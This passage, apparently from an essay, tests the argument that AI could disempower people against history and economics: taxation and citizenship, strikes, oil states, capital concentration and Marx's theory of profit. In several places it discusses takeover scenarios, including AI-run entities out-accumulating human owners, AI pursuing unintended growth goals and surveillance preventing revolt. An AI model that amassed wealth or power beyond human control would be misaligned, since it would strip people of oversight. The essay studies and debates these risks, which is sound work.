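Tilly concluded that broad citizenship depends on heavy domestic taxation, mass military recruitment and alliances between classes. He also thought governments that relied on domestic taxes were more likely to consult their citizens, and to be bound by the result, than governments that relied on export revenue. This is close to the AI disempowerment argument, though Tilly was writing in 1995 about armies and taxes.

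Tilly's history also includes cases that complicate the link between being needed and having political rights. Mussolini and Hitler emphasized citizenship while abolishing democracy. French women worked and paid taxes throughout the nineteenth century but did not vote until the 1940s. Tilly also accepted that newer states could copy democratic institutions from abroad without going through centuries of war and bargaining.

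Rights can also outlast the need that helped create them. In 1971, during the Vietnam War, the United States lowered its voting age to 18 after campaigners argued that anyone old enough to fight was old enough to vote. The government stopped drafting people two years later, but 18-year-olds kept the vote. This is only weak evidence against the AI argument, because the state still wanted their work and taxes.

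### Strikes and the coal supply

Workers could refuse to work as well as to fight. In *Capitalist Development and Democracy* (1992), Dietrich Rueschemeyer, Evelyne Huber Stephens and John Stephens compared the history of democracy in Europe, Latin America and the Caribbean. They found that organised workers pushed for wider suffrage more consistently than any other class. Large landowners who relied on cheap labour resisted most, while the middle class took different sides in different countries. Like Marx, they stressed that industry brings workers together where they can organise. But workers seldom won the vote without allies from other classes.

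In Belgium, a general strike in April 1893 pushed parliament into giving every adult man a vote, though men with property or education got extra votes. Workers struck again in 1902 to end this inequality but failed.

In *Carbon Democracy* (2011), the political theorist Timothy Mitchell traces such leverage to the way coal was mined and transported. By the late nineteenth century, industrial countries depended on coal, which came from a limited number of mines and travelled through a few railways and ports. Miners worked underground in small groups, where managers could not easily supervise them. Together with railwaymen and dockers, they could cut off a country's energy supply. Mitchell argues that they used this structural power to win votes, union rights and social insurance.

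Oil made it harder for workers to cut off the energy supply. It takes fewer workers to produce than coal, and they work above ground, where managers can watch them. Pipelines do much of the work that railwaymen did, and a tanker can sail to another port if dockers go on strike. Mitchell thinks American planners encouraged western Europe to switch from coal to oil after the Second World War partly to weaken the miners.

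Oil workers still had some power. In late 1978, Iranian oil workers went on strike and helped bring down the shah, but the government that replaced him wasn't a democracy.

Being needed for work is not enough to win political rights. Planters in the American South depended on the labour of enslaved people, who had no political rights. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates today, foreigners do most of the work but cannot vote. Tilly notes that employers have often preferred foreign workers because the threat of expulsion made them more compliant and harder to organise. People gain leverage only if they can withhold what the powerful need and survive the consequences.

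### Voting as an alternative to revolution

Britain's parliament of rich men extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884, even though poorer voters were likely to demand higher taxes on the rich. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue that its members feared a revolution and that no other promise would have prevented one.

A simplified version of their model, with invented numbers, shows why. Suppose that a poor family earns 50 a year, and that taxes on the rich could raise this to 65. After a revolution it would have 60, because the fighting would destroy some of the country's wealth. The rich can promise to share, but they will keep the promise only in years when the poor are able to revolt. If such a year comes once in ten, the family can expect an average of 51.5, so it does better by revolting while it has the chance. If the poor get the vote, they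 can set the tax themselves and have 65 every year, so they have no reason to revolt.

Now suppose that the poor are so well organised that they could revolt in eight years out of ten. If the rich share only in those years, the family gets an average of 62, which is more than it would get from a revolution, so the rich can keep the vote to themselves. People who pose a constant threat of revolt can therefore win welfare without political power. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this may explain why nineteenth-century Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, created a welfare state.

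Some of the British evidence fits their account. Taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to about 19% in 1927, and income inequality fell sharply between 1871 and 1901. But the First World War also raised taxes, and wages were growing quickly in those decades for other reasons. Acemoglu and Robinson consider three rival explanations for the reforms: the elite's values changed, factions within the elite wanted new supporters, or the middle class forced the reforms through. They think all three probably contributed, especially to votes for women, but that fear of revolution was the main reason the poor got the vote in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden.

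In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the poor have influence because they could seize the country's wealth, not because they could strike, so they might keep that influence after losing their jobs. Automation might make revolution more tempting, since the owners would have more to lose. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that AI surveillance and autonomous weapons could make revolution impossible, and in the model the rich share nothing if that happens before they extend the vote. But Acemoglu and Robinson assume that the rich can't take the vote back once they have extended it, because it is hard to exclude people who have already formed parties. They present this as a reasonable simplification. The two sides of the AI debate disagree about whether it would still be true if AI fully replaced human labor.

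### Governments that live on oil

States with so much oil that their governments need little from most citizens come closest to a test. In *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, Ross (2013) reviewed the research and found robust evidence that oil wealth makes authoritarian governments last longer. He also found that it increases some types of corruption and, under certain conditions, is associated with violent conflict in poorer countries. The usual explanation for why these governments last longer is that oil money lets rulers keep taxes low and buy support.

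Haber and Menaldo found no sign that oil makes countries less democratic in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Earlier studies that linked oil to authoritarian rule had mostly compared countries with each other over a few decades. Such comparisons can mislead, because Saudi Arabia differs from Denmark in many ways besides oil. A country may also depend on oil because bad government has prevented other industries from growing. Haber and Menaldo instead compared countries with their own past, using data going back to 1800. This removes the influence of anything about a country that stays the same, such as its location.

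Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that Haber and Menaldo were right about the period before the 1970s but wrong about the period after about 1980. Before 1918, no country produced at least $100 worth of oil per person a year, in 2007 dollars. Only four did in 1949, compared with 49 in 2006. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept most of the profits. Governments then seized the companies' assets or forced worse contracts on them, and the money began to reach rulers.

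Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without oil became democracies at more than twice the rate of oil producers. The difference is fivefold if only countries with at least $500 worth of oil per person are counted as producers.

Adding more years of data can therefore hide an effect. Suppose oil made no difference to democracy for 175 years, then kept a country's democracy score 10 points lower for the next 30. A researcher who averaged all 205 years would find a drop of only about 1.5 points and might dismiss it as noise.

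Haber and Menaldo also examined 53 countries that relied on natural resources. Most had become more democratic over time, so they concluded that resources could have harmed democracy in at most eight of them. Andersen and Ross reply that one cannot measure the effect of oil by looking only at countries that have it. Countries without oil democratized further and faster over the same years, so oil may have slowed democratization even in countries that became more democratic.

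The timing supports the AI argument. Governments had oil in their territory long before the 1970s, but it strengthened authoritarian rule only once they controlled the income. These results are about autocracies that fail to become democracies, but the AI argument also predicts that existing democracies will decay. The evidence on that prediction is more reassuring. The Intelligence Curse cites Masi and Ricciuti, who found in 2019 that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that countries that were already relatively democratic did not.

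Norway is the best-known example. It had been a stable democracy with an honest civil service for decades before it found oil, and it now has a public fund worth more than $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine say people will know that the intelligence curse is taking hold when government revenue in other rich countries looks more like that of Norway, Saudi Arabia or the Democratic Republic of Congo. But by their own figures, Norway gets about 30% of its revenue from oil, and Congo, where almost three-quarters of people live on less than $2.15 a day, gets about a third from mining. This measure barely distinguishes the two countries, so it is not much use as a warning sign.

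Autocracies with similar resources also differ in how well they provide for their people. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had about the same resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat ruled each country for decades. Between 1971 and 2010, child mortality fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman and from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, argue that rulers like Oman's built welfare states because they faced credible threats of revolt. Their explanation fits Acemoglu and Robinson's model better than it fits the idea that rulers care only about taxable work. Drago and Laine reply that a ruler who gives in can later return to repression.

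Alaska, another oil-rich democracy, abolished its state income tax in 1980 and since 1982 has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend from a public fund built on oil revenue. Alaskans have kept their political rights even though the state doesn't tax their wages. But neither Alaska nor Norway is close to full substitution. Norway still relies on workers for most of its revenue, and Alaska belongs to a larger country that taxes its residents and protects their right to vote.

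### Why governments built schools

Kulveit and colleagues think states built schools largely because they needed skilled workers and willing soldiers. They point to South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments had to invest in education and the rule of law, and these investments helped bring about democracy after two generations.

One of the works they cite for this argument gives a different reason for mass schooling. In *Education or Indoctrination?* (2022), the political scientist Agustina Paglayan argues that governments in Europe and Latin America built primary school systems largely to make people obedient. They tended to expand schooling after civil wars, when rulers had seen how dangerous an unruly population could be. After Chile's civil war of 1859, for example, the government expanded schooling more in the provinces that had rebelled. If it had mainly wanted skilled workers,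 it would probably have favoured places where employers needed them.

Paglayan's work weakens the claim that states educated people because they needed skilled labour. It is less of a problem for the broader claim that states invest in people because they depend on them, since a ruler who needs obedience also depends on people. Drago and Laine expect governments to stop funding schools, but Paglayan's work suggests that a government that feared millions of unemployed citizens might keep schools open to teach loyalty, at least until surveillance became a cheaper way to keep order. The survival of public schools would then be weak evidence that the government still served its people.

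### Pensioners, children and disabled people

Many people already have rights and an income without any leverage at work. Retired people, young children and adults too disabled to work cannot strike, yet rich democracies pay pensions, protect children and give disabled people legal rights. If a state looked after people only because it needed their work, it would have little reason to do any of this.

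Drago and Laine say the powerful care about people who can vote as well as people who make them money. This can explain the pensions, since pensioners vote in large numbers. But if votes alone can protect people who don't work, they might also protect everyone after AI has fully replaced human labor. The explanation also doesn't cover children, who have neither votes nor jobs.

A better reply is that all these people live among workers and voters whom the state still needs. A nurse supports public pensions because her father receives one and she expects to receive one herself. Children have parents who vote, and most children will later work and pay taxes. States have often mistreated people who had no such protectors. In the twentieth century, American states sterilised more than 60,000 people, many of them in institutions for people with disabilities or mental illness, where few voters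 paid attention to what happened.

This reply is plausible, but it's hard to test because no country has pensioners without workers. The decline of American unions offers a partial test. The share of workers in unions has fallen from about a third in the 1950s to about a tenth. If pensioners depended mainly on the leverage of organised workers, their benefits should have fallen sharply. Instead, the public pension system survived, and in 1965 Congress added public health insurance for older people. Votes seem to have protected pensioners better than strikes did. But the government still taxed workers throughout this period, so the example doesn't show what votes could do if it no longer needed to tax wages.

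### When everyone's income comes from the state

If nobody earned a wage, most people would need public payments to live. Kulveit and colleagues fear that a government that funded these payments by taxing AI companies would gain power over its citizens.

Alaska has already had a mild version of this problem. Its constitution protects the money in the public fund but does not guarantee the dividend. In 2016, after oil prices had fallen, Governor Bill Walker cut that year's payment by about half, to $1,022, and the state supreme court later upheld the cut. Walker abandoned his campaign for re-election in 2018, and the candidate who won had promised to restore the full dividend. The legislature still sets the payment each year, usually well below what the old formula would have given. Being able to vote out a governor did not secure the full dividend for Alaskans. Most of them had other income,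 though, so they did not depend on the government's goodwill for food and housing.

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, want governments to legislate while they still have reasons to care about citizens. They propose a token tax, a surcharge on the use of AI models, which companies measure and bill in small pieces of text called tokens. At a 10% rate, a company that charged a customer $1 for tokens would pay the government 10 cents. The money would go to the country where the customer used the model, so countries without their own AI companies would also benefit.

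Cloud companies, which run many of the models, would check the number of tokens against their own records. Irwin and colleagues admit that nobody can yet do this reliably without access to the model's inner workings. A firm could also avoid the checks by running an open model on its own computers. Irwin and colleagues call for more research on both problems, so the proposal isn't ready for a finance ministry to adopt.

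They base the urgency partly on a comparison with oil states, which they overstate. They write that most citizens of states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with Oman's low child mortality. They want governments to pass a law early, but in response to critics who fear the tax would discourage innovation, they suggest phasing it in only once AI profits reach transformative levels. A government could do both by passing a law now that takes effect later, but by then the companies would be much richer and could lobby for its repeal before they had paid anything.

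The tax would also apply only to final consumption, to avoid discouraging investment in AI, so a chatbot that one business sells to another would be exempt. Revenue would therefore depend on people having money to spend. If companies traded mostly with each other, as Drago and Laine imagine, the tax would raise little. Irwin and colleagues design it for an earlier stage, when wages have become a much smaller share of income but people are still the main consumers.

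Even a token tax that raised plenty of money would not answer Kulveit and colleagues' objection, because the government would still depend on AI for revenue. Passing the tax early would help more if the same law gave citizens a legal right to the proceeds that later governments would find hard to remove. Workers could still strike for such a law today, and governments still want their taxes. Norway's example suggests that it helps to have strong institutions before the money arrives. However, Irwin and colleagues focus on how to collect the tax, not on who should be entitled to the money.

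## Would owners of capital keep their power?

Every plan to tax AI companies and share the proceeds depends on people still owning those companies. Marxists also assume that people will remain the owners when they predict that owners will gain from automation. The sharpest difference between the two theses is that the AI disempowerment argument gives reasons to doubt this assumption. Once machines do nearly all the work, owners of capital might end up with everything, a few people who control the best AI might push the other owners aside, or the owners might lose their power along with everyone else.

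### If the owners win

*Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, describes how owners of capital could end up with nearly everything. It starts from the French economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality tends to grow without limit unless wars or spendthrift heirs interrupt it, because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because tools needed workers to use them. As owners accumulated capital, each extra unit therefore earned less, while workers' pay rose. If robots could use the tools instead, owners could keep adding machines without driving down their own returns, and nearly all income would go to them.

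The present distribution of capital would then matter a great deal. About a quarter of Americans own nothing or owe more than they own. The poorest half hold about half of their wealth in housing, which would gain little value from automation because cheap houses aren't useful for making chips or robots. Company shares would gain value, but the richest 1% of American households own 54% of publicly traded shares, and the poorest half own 1%. Ordinary savers can't easily buy into private companies, which have grown from 8% to 19% of US corporate capital since 2000.

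New fortunes have often overtaken old ones because founders keep a large stake in the companies they start. That would stop if the entrepreneurs were AI systems owned by people who were already rich. A family that spent its capital could never earn it back, and poor countries could no longer catch up by importing machines for their underused workers. Trammell and Patel conclude that nearly everything would eventually belong to the people who start out richest, save most and invest for the very long run, or to their heirs.

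Ten days later the economist Brian Albrecht replied in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026). He accepts that capital's share of income could reach 70 or 80%, but thinks it would reach 100% only under very special conditions. Investors keep adding machines only while the next one earns enough to cover its loss of value and reward them for saving. Albrecht suggests that AI hardware might lose 30% of its value a year, because the rapid progress that lets machines replace people also makes older machines obsolete. He suggests that savers want at least another 3%, so each new machine would have to earn at least 33% a year, however many already existed.

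Albrecht allows one other route, in which machines substitute perfectly for people and labour becomes worthless. In Restrepo's model, though, wages do not collapse even with perfect substitution.

Albrecht mostly disputes how completely the owners would win. With 80% of all income, they would still dominate. The remaining 20% would give workers leverage only if firms couldn't easily replace them with machines.

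Trammell and Patel's remedy is a global tax on capital, with higher rates for wealthier owners. Albrecht thinks workers would end up paying it. Suppose savers insist on 5% after tax and governments take half of all returns. A machine must then earn 10% before tax, so nobody builds machines that would have earned 7%, and the people who would have worked with them produce less and earn less. If every country charged the same rates, owners couldn't escape the tax by moving their capital abroad, but they could still save less and spend more.

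This objection to heavy capital taxes is serious while people still work alongside machines, but weaker once hardly anyone earns a wage. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Dos Capital* (2026) that such an economy would be so rich that a very small tax could keep everyone comfortable, if people still had the power to collect it.

Trammell and Patel suggest that people who are no longer needed for production might still have political power, because power can also come from the ability to destroy. They think AI may spread this ability widely, for example by helping people to engineer viruses. They hope societies could find a milder version of this threat that is still strong enough to win people a say. In a comment on their essay, Jan Kulveit replied that viruses endanger people more than they endanger a state that runs on machines. A government that did feel threatened would also have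 a reason to keep its population small and confined. The threat does seem a poor replacement for a strike, since the weapon would mainly kill other citizens.

### If a few owners push out the rest

Trammell and Patel assume that in the long run everyone with the same budget can buy equally good AI investment advice. They allow that a few investors with private knowledge might do better early on. A larger gap would open if a company kept its best model for itself. It could use the model to design drugs more cheaply than any drug company, then move into insurance and shipping. Shareholders in its rivals would keep their shares, but the shares would be worth very little.

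Marxists could explain this without changing their theory. Marx expected large capitalists to absorb small ones, a process he called centralisation, and the ruined owners to join the class below them. Frase's rentism also has owners who live by charging everyone else for access. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that owners of AI could turn economic power into political power. A company that wrote the rules for its own industry could then protect its lead.

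Trammell and Patel note that most of the growth railways made possible went to people who bought and sold goods, not to the railways' engineers or owners. If AI companies had to compete on price, the gains from AI might similarly go to the firms that used it, or to the owners of power stations and land, rather than to the AI companies. The comparison works less well for an AI company so far ahead that it had no real competitors.

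A large lead would not have to be permanent either. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentrated control of AI does not by itself show that disempowerment would last, and that anyone who predicts lasting disempowerment must explain why the available ways to correct it would fail. Trammell and Patel mention one possible correction, a 2025 proposal by the philosopher Nick Bostrom to merge the leading AI projects into a few publicly traded companies, regulated like utilities. Small investors could then share in the profits, though people without savings would still get nothing.

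### What happened to the landed aristocracy

Beren Millidge, the AI researcher whom Kulveit and colleagues cite on the English landowners, argues that today's owners of capital could lose their power as the aristocracy did. Before the industrial revolution, land was the main productive asset, and the aristocrats who owned most of it also controlled politics. Factories and railways needed large investments, so rich landowners looked well placed to profit. Yet within one or two centuries they lost most of their relative power, in some countries without any violence.

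Millidge gives several reasons for the decline. Landowners knew what a field would yield and could set the rent to take almost everything the tenant could spare. They did not know what a cotton mill would make, so mill owners kept most of the earnings from a good site. Mills also produced far more per acre than farms, and a successful owner could build the next one out of profits without borrowing from a lord.

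Buying a little of everything through index funds may not protect modern investors from this fate, because these funds mainly hold established companies, while much of the growth in an economic revolution comes from firms too new to be included. Even an investor who picks the right company may have little control over it, because its managers know much more about the business.

Even small losses add up. If established owners lost 1% of their remaining share of the economy in each round of investment, they would have about half of it after 69 rounds. If they lost half each time, they would have less than 1% after seven rounds.

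Critics answered that the heirs of European nobles are still rich on average. This is true of many families that kept their estates, but it leaves out those that revolutions and land reforms ruined. Millidge's argument is also about relative power. He accepts that a minor aristocrat today probably lives better than a powerful lord did several centuries ago.

A bigger problem with the comparison is that industrialists were people with legal rights, who could keep their profits and buy land. An AI system that runs a company today does so for the shareholders. One critic pointed out that if AI systems faithfully served their owners, people would be like aristocrats whose industrialists all worked to make them richer. The history supports Millidge's conclusion only if AI can build up wealth for itself.

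### An example with two kinds of owner

Suppose that people own 99% of all capital and spend four-tenths of what it earns. Entities run by AI own the other 1%, and they reinvest everything. Both earn the same return, r, so human capital grows by 0.6r a year and AI-run capital by r. The two are equal after t years, when

99 × (1 + 0.6r)^t = (1 + r)^t

which gives

t = ln 99 ÷ ln[(1 + r) ÷ (1 + 0.6r)]

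| Yearly return | Growth of human capital | Growth of AI-run capital | Years until the two are equal | Size of human capital by then |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 6% | 10% | about 124 | about 1,400 times the start |
| 30% | 18% | 30% | about 47 | about 2,600 times the start |

At a 10% return, another 124 years would reverse the original shares, leaving people with 1%. They would not be poor, because their capital and spending would have grown throughout. This relative disempowerment could happen without anyone stealing from them.

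The dates depend heavily on how much people spend. At a 10% return, people would stay ahead for about 500 years if they spent only a tenth of their earnings, and forever if they spent nothing. A 40% tax on the AI-run entities' earnings would hold the shares at 99% and 1%, even if people spent all of the revenue.

The example follows from Trammell and Patel's own reasoning. They expect the most patient savers to end up with nearly all wealth, and an entity with no living expenses, retirement or heirs who might squander its money is more patient than any family. Mowshowitz finds it odd that they predict the growth of charitable trusts but not of AI-run wealth. Trammell and Patel could reply that the most frugal families would also reinvest nearly everything. Those families could keep pace, but they would be a tiny fraction of humanity.

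### Could AI own assets and keep them?

All of this assumes that AI-run entities can own and keep assets. Longreads' *To Whom Does the World Belong* (2024) states that current AI systems cannot own property, or accumulate and spend money. So under present law, some person or organisation would own the 1% in the example.

Some legal scholars want to change this. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue, which corporations already have. They argue that under today's law, people and AI systems would each do best by disabling or destroying the other, even though conflict would badly harm both. If AI systems had these rights, the two sides could trade instead, and both would have something to lose from a fight. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes AI-run corporations called "A-corps" and considers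 the objection that AI could come to control much of the economy. It replies that AI will become more important to the economy anyway, and that people will still be able to vote and regulate. That reply is reassuring only if votes would keep their force under full substitution.

AI might also build up wealth without any new rights. A company that paid no dividends and followed an AI system's advice on every investment would grow as the AI-run entities do in the example. Its shareholders could stop this if they could force a payout, but a charitable foundation has no shareholders. Although American foundations must normally spend 5% of their assets a year, one that earned 30% would still grow by about 25%, compared with 18% for human capital in the example. Drago and Laine's proposed ban on AI owning assets would not prevent this if the foundation's human trustees always took the AI's advice.

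Owners also need somebody to protect their property. People could tax or confiscate AI-run wealth whenever it worried them if they still controlled the state, but without that control their own property might be just as insecure. In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi argues that AI systems which shared a property system with people would have a selfish reason not to rob them, because any of the systems might be robbed next. He compares this to Alaska, where roughly $1 trillion of property not owned by the federal government is safe even though the other states could in theory change the law and take it.

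Mowshowitz replies that powerful groups have often seized the property of weaker ones while respecting each other's. In the nineteenth century, for example, the United States took land from Native American nations while its courts protected settlers' property. Assadi's argument would be stronger if people and AI systems owned shares in the same companies, because nobody could easily take from one group without frightening the other.

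In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson doubts that AI able to do everything would still be under human control and subject to the property laws of 2025. His doubt applies to Trammell and Patel's rich heirs as well as to the AI-run entities, since both depend on property law.

Fast growth would therefore dispossess the owners only if the law let AI-run entities keep their profits, or if the owners lost practical control of companies they legally own. Millidge himself sees little commercial reason to build fully independent AI agents, because customers want systems that do what they ask. Others think companies will build them anyway, because a system that can pursue a goal for years is worth more.

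### The capitalist as capital's agent

Marx already described owners as servants of a process they did not control. A farmer who sells corn to buy clothes has met her goal once she has the clothes. A merchant who buys cotton for £100 and sells it for £110 has no such stopping point, because he can reinvest the £110 to make more. Marx wrote that someone whose only motive is this endless expansion acts as "capital personified and endowed with consciousness and a will".

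Competition forces the merchant to keep accumulating even if he tires of it. Marx argued that a capitalist must keep enlarging his capital merely to preserve it, and called him one wheel in a social mechanism. He described the money an owner spends on himself as a "robbery" of accumulation, though he knew that rich manufacturers lived well and noted that some display helped them get credit. In the example, the four-tenths that people spend is robbery in this sense, and it is the only reason they fall behind.

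The idea that an economic system steers the people at the top of it is therefore at least as old as *Capital*. But in Marx's account the system still needed human workers, and he described accumulation as increasing "the mass of human beings exploited" by the capitalist. He expected these same workers to end the system. In the AI argument, workers no longer have the power to stop production, and the owners may be dispensable too.

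Marx's account of capital's drive to grow was partly a figure of speech for what people do when they compete for profit. An AI system might pursue growth more literally, because engineers had trained it to do so. That training might give it no reason to stop, even if its owner wanted to enjoy the money instead.

### Whom does "humanity" include?

Many on the left object to the claim that humanity will lose power, because it puts a warehouse worker on the same side as the billionaire who employs her. Overland, an Australian magazine, complains that people who ask whether AI will enslave humanity treat the harm that capital already does as a speculative future threat. It attributes recent advances in machine learning to surveillance and to companies big enough to seize everyone's data. OpenAI says it wants AGI to benefit "all of humanity", but Truthdig's *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival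 of the Species?* argues that pursuing this future would be catastrophic for most people.

Talk of humanity can also hide who makes the decisions. Bareis and Ackerl argue that the story of catastrophic AI already affects the balance of power and shapes policy. Suppose that, to protect humanity, a government allowed only three companies to build advanced AI. Their shareholders would gain a protected market, and people who lost their jobs to the AI might have no say in its use.

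People who make the AI disempowerment argument can reply that they do consider who gains. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, covers the concentration of power and the unfair distribution of benefits. One contributor warned that poorer countries are very vulnerable because richer ones control most AI resources. Laine's fear of a frozen society is partly about people who start with talent but no capital. Bales notes that a cruel dictator losing control of society differs from citizens losing democratic control, so one can worry about disempowerment without valuing every human's power equally.

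Another reply is that if owners also lost power, no human class, including capitalists, would have won, so "humanity" would be the right word for who lost. This is correct about the end of the process, but in the example with a 10% return, AI-run capital takes 124 years just to catch up with human capital. A family with no capital and no wages would lose its economic power on the first day. In the meantime, the owners would make most of the decisions, including how much independence to give AI.

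Some writers combine the two views. In *Extinction-level capitalism*, the lawyer and programmer Matthew Butterick argues that AI could corrode liberal democracy just by concentrating capital further, even while working as intended. *My cover story in Jacobin on AI, capitalism and the x-risk*, a journalist's summary of his own article, points out that powerful industrialists spend enormous sums on AI while admitting that it could wipe out humanity. Class then helps to explain how a small group can take such a risk with everyone's lives, including their own.

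### If everyone owned the machines

The two theses have different implications for a society in which every citizen owns an equal share of all AI systems and robots and nobody can sell their share. This arrangement should end the danger if private ownership causes it, but people could still be in danger if the cause is that they no longer run the economy.

Trammell and Patel sketch such an economy in a footnote. The state owns all the capital but doesn't have to plan production, because AI entrepreneurs compete, try new products and respond to prices. People receive money, vote and choose what to buy, but make no decisions about production. Trammell and Patel think the main reason to keep private property in an automated economy would be to spread power among many people. If that didn't matter, they write, the state might as well own everything and share the income equally.

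Marxists would have to explain how citizens could control what they owned. Suppose voters want to close a mine that pollutes a river, but the AI managers forecast that this would cause a copper shortage, and nobody can check the forecast without asking another AI system. If voters nearly always defer to such forecasts, they own the mine only in the sense that a small shareholder owns an oil company. A Marxist could answer that common ownership means real control and not just a legal title, but people would still have to find a way to direct systems with more expertise than they had. Marx could assume that workers who took over a factory would know how to run it, but after full substitution there might be nobody with that experience. Marxists would also need an answer to Drago and Laine's warning about states that take control of the economy and never give it up.

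Much of Kulveit and colleagues' argument relies on firms replacing people because their competitors do. A country that owned all its AI in common could keep people in charge of important decisions and accept slower growth, at least if other countries left it alone. If this arrangement would end the danger, then the Marxists were right that capitalism caused it. To show otherwise, Kulveit and colleagues would need to explain convincingly how citizens could lose control of machines that they owned together and were under no pressure to trust. Officials might, for example, delegate decisions because it was easier, or AI systems might pursue goals that their designers never intended.

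## Can an economy run without wage earners?

Full automation might ruin the owners even if AI systems never threatened their control. Some writers argue that an economy without wage earners would destroy its own profits, for two reasons. The first is that only human labour creates surplus value, so machines that run without people can't yield any. The second is that people without wages can't buy what the machines make. If either argument is right, owners will always need other people as workers or customers, and those people will keep some leverage.

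### Profit when wages almost disappear

Marx set out the argument about profit in *Capital Vol. III*, which Engels published in 1894, after Marx's death. He divided capital into constant capital (c), which pays for machines, buildings and materials, and variable capital (v), which pays wages. On his theory of value, all the surplus value (s) comes from the labour that v pays for. The rate of profit is

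s ÷ (c + v)

Suppose that people work half the day to cover their wages and half for the owner, so that s always equals v.

| Constant capital (c) | Wages (v) | Surplus value (s) | Rate of profit |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 80 | 20 | 20 | 20% |
| 180 | 20 | 20 | 10% |
| 199 | 1 | 1 | 0.5% |

The figures in the top row of the table are Marx's own. He expected the rate of profit to fall as capital grew, but he also expected total profit to rise. In another of his examples, the workforce grows from two million to three million while constant capital grows from 4 million to 15 million. Surplus value rises by half, from 2 million to 3 million, yet the rate of profit drops from 33⅓% to 16⅔%. For total profit to rise in this way, capitalists must keep hiring more people. In the bottom row, they have stopped doing so, and total profit has nearly vanished too.

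Marx briefly considers such a case in *Capital Vol. III Part III*, where he writes that progress which reduced the absolute number of workers "would cause a revolution", because most people would no longer have a place in production. He doesn't explain there how people with no work to withhold would carry out the revolution.

Chris Harman, a British Marxist who defended the falling rate of profit, acknowledged that many Marxists reject it entirely. Marx called the fall a tendency, and in a chapter on counteracting influences he asked why the rate had not fallen faster. Cheaper machines are one possible answer. If better methods cut the cost of the machines and materials in the middle row from 180 to 80, the rate goes back up to 20%. In 1961 the Japanese economist Nobuo Okishio proved that the general rate of profit can't fall in a competitive economy where real wages stay the same and firms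 adopt only methods that cut their costs.

Complete automation creates a further problem for the argument. In Marx's theory, a machine's value depends on the labour needed to make it. Once robots dig the ore and build the other robots, new machines contain no labour, so c falls towards zero along with v and s. The rate of profit, s ÷ (c + v), then becomes 0 ÷ 0, which is undefined, so nobody can use the formula to predict that owners would earn nothing.

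Timcke, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Accumulation*, applies Marx's argument to today's AI industry. He estimates that training costs rose from several million dollars for OpenAI's GPT-3 to between $50 million and $100 million for GPT-4. Most of this pays for computing equipment and energy, with only a small part going to wages. He also points to the industry's persistent losses. But new industries often lose money while they build up, so losses are weak evidence that AI companies are short of surplus labour. By Timcke's own figures, Anthropic's annual recurring revenue had reached $47 billion by mid-2026.

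### Who buys what the machines make?

The argument about demand doesn't depend on Marx's theory of value, though he made a version of it. In his account, an owner has exploited his workers as soon as the goods are finished, but he makes no profit until somebody buys the goods. Competition keeps wages low, which limits what workers can buy, and owners hold back part of their own spending to invest. This can lead to a realization crisis, in which owners can't sell all their goods at a profit.

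The Polish-born revolutionary Rosa Luxemburg, in *The Accumulation of Capital* (1913), thought this was a permanent problem. Suppose workers buy goods worth 100, owners consume goods worth 40, and owners want to turn the remaining 60 into new capital. They could buy machines from each other, but those machines would produce even more goods the following year, and she could not see who would buy them. She concluded that capitalism needed outside buyers, such as peasants and people in colonies, and could no longer grow once it had absorbed them all. By her reasoning, full automation would make the problem much worse, because the workers' purchases of 100 would disappear too.

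The economist Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky had argued the opposite about a decade earlier. He claimed that firms' demand for machines and materials could replace people's demand for food and clothing without limit, provided that each industry grew in the right proportion to the others. In a passage quoted by the Bolshevik theorist Bukharin in *Imperialism and the Accumulation of Capital* (1925), he imagines an economy with one worker left, who keeps all the machines running. The machines make new machines as well as goods for the capitalists. "The working class will disappear," Tugan-Baranovsky writes, but all the output is still sold. If the capitalists consume less, industry uses more coal and iron to produce more coal and iron, until the minerals run out.

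Luxemburg replied that Tugan-Baranovsky's only proof was a copy of Marx's numerical tables with different figures. She wrote that such growth could continue indefinitely on paper. Bukharin rejected her view that growth required outside buyers, but he also thought Tugan-Baranovsky's claim was absurd. He argued that coal and iron eventually go into machines that make consumer goods such as cloth, so an economy this automated would produce far more of these goods than the capitalists could use. If coal and iron served only to produce more coal and iron, the last worker's labor would be pointless.

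Bukharin shows that this economy would be pointless for people, but not that it would break down. His objection is also awkward for a Marxist. Marx denied that capitalists could solve the problem by consuming the surplus themselves, because they aim to expand their capital rather than to consume. Such an owner is the customer Tugan-Baranovsky needed, because he buys more machines simply to have more capital.

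### Kalecki's equation

The Polish economist Michał Kalecki showed that owners can indeed provide each other's profits. In *The Marxian equations of reproduction and modern economics* (1968), he assumes, as Marx did, that workers don't save. Take a closed economy without a government. All income goes to wages or profits, and people use all output for consumption or investment, so

wages + profits = workers' consumption + owners' consumption + investment

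Workers spend all their wages, so wages and workers' consumption cancel out:

profits = owners' consumption + investment

Firms as a whole get back the wages they pay when workers spend them, so wages don't change total profits. heteconomist's *Some Intuition on the Profit Equation, Courtesy of Kalecki* quotes a well-known summary, "workers spend what they get and capitalists get what they spend". If investment is 60 and owners' consumption is 40, profits are 100 whether workers earn 100 or nothing.

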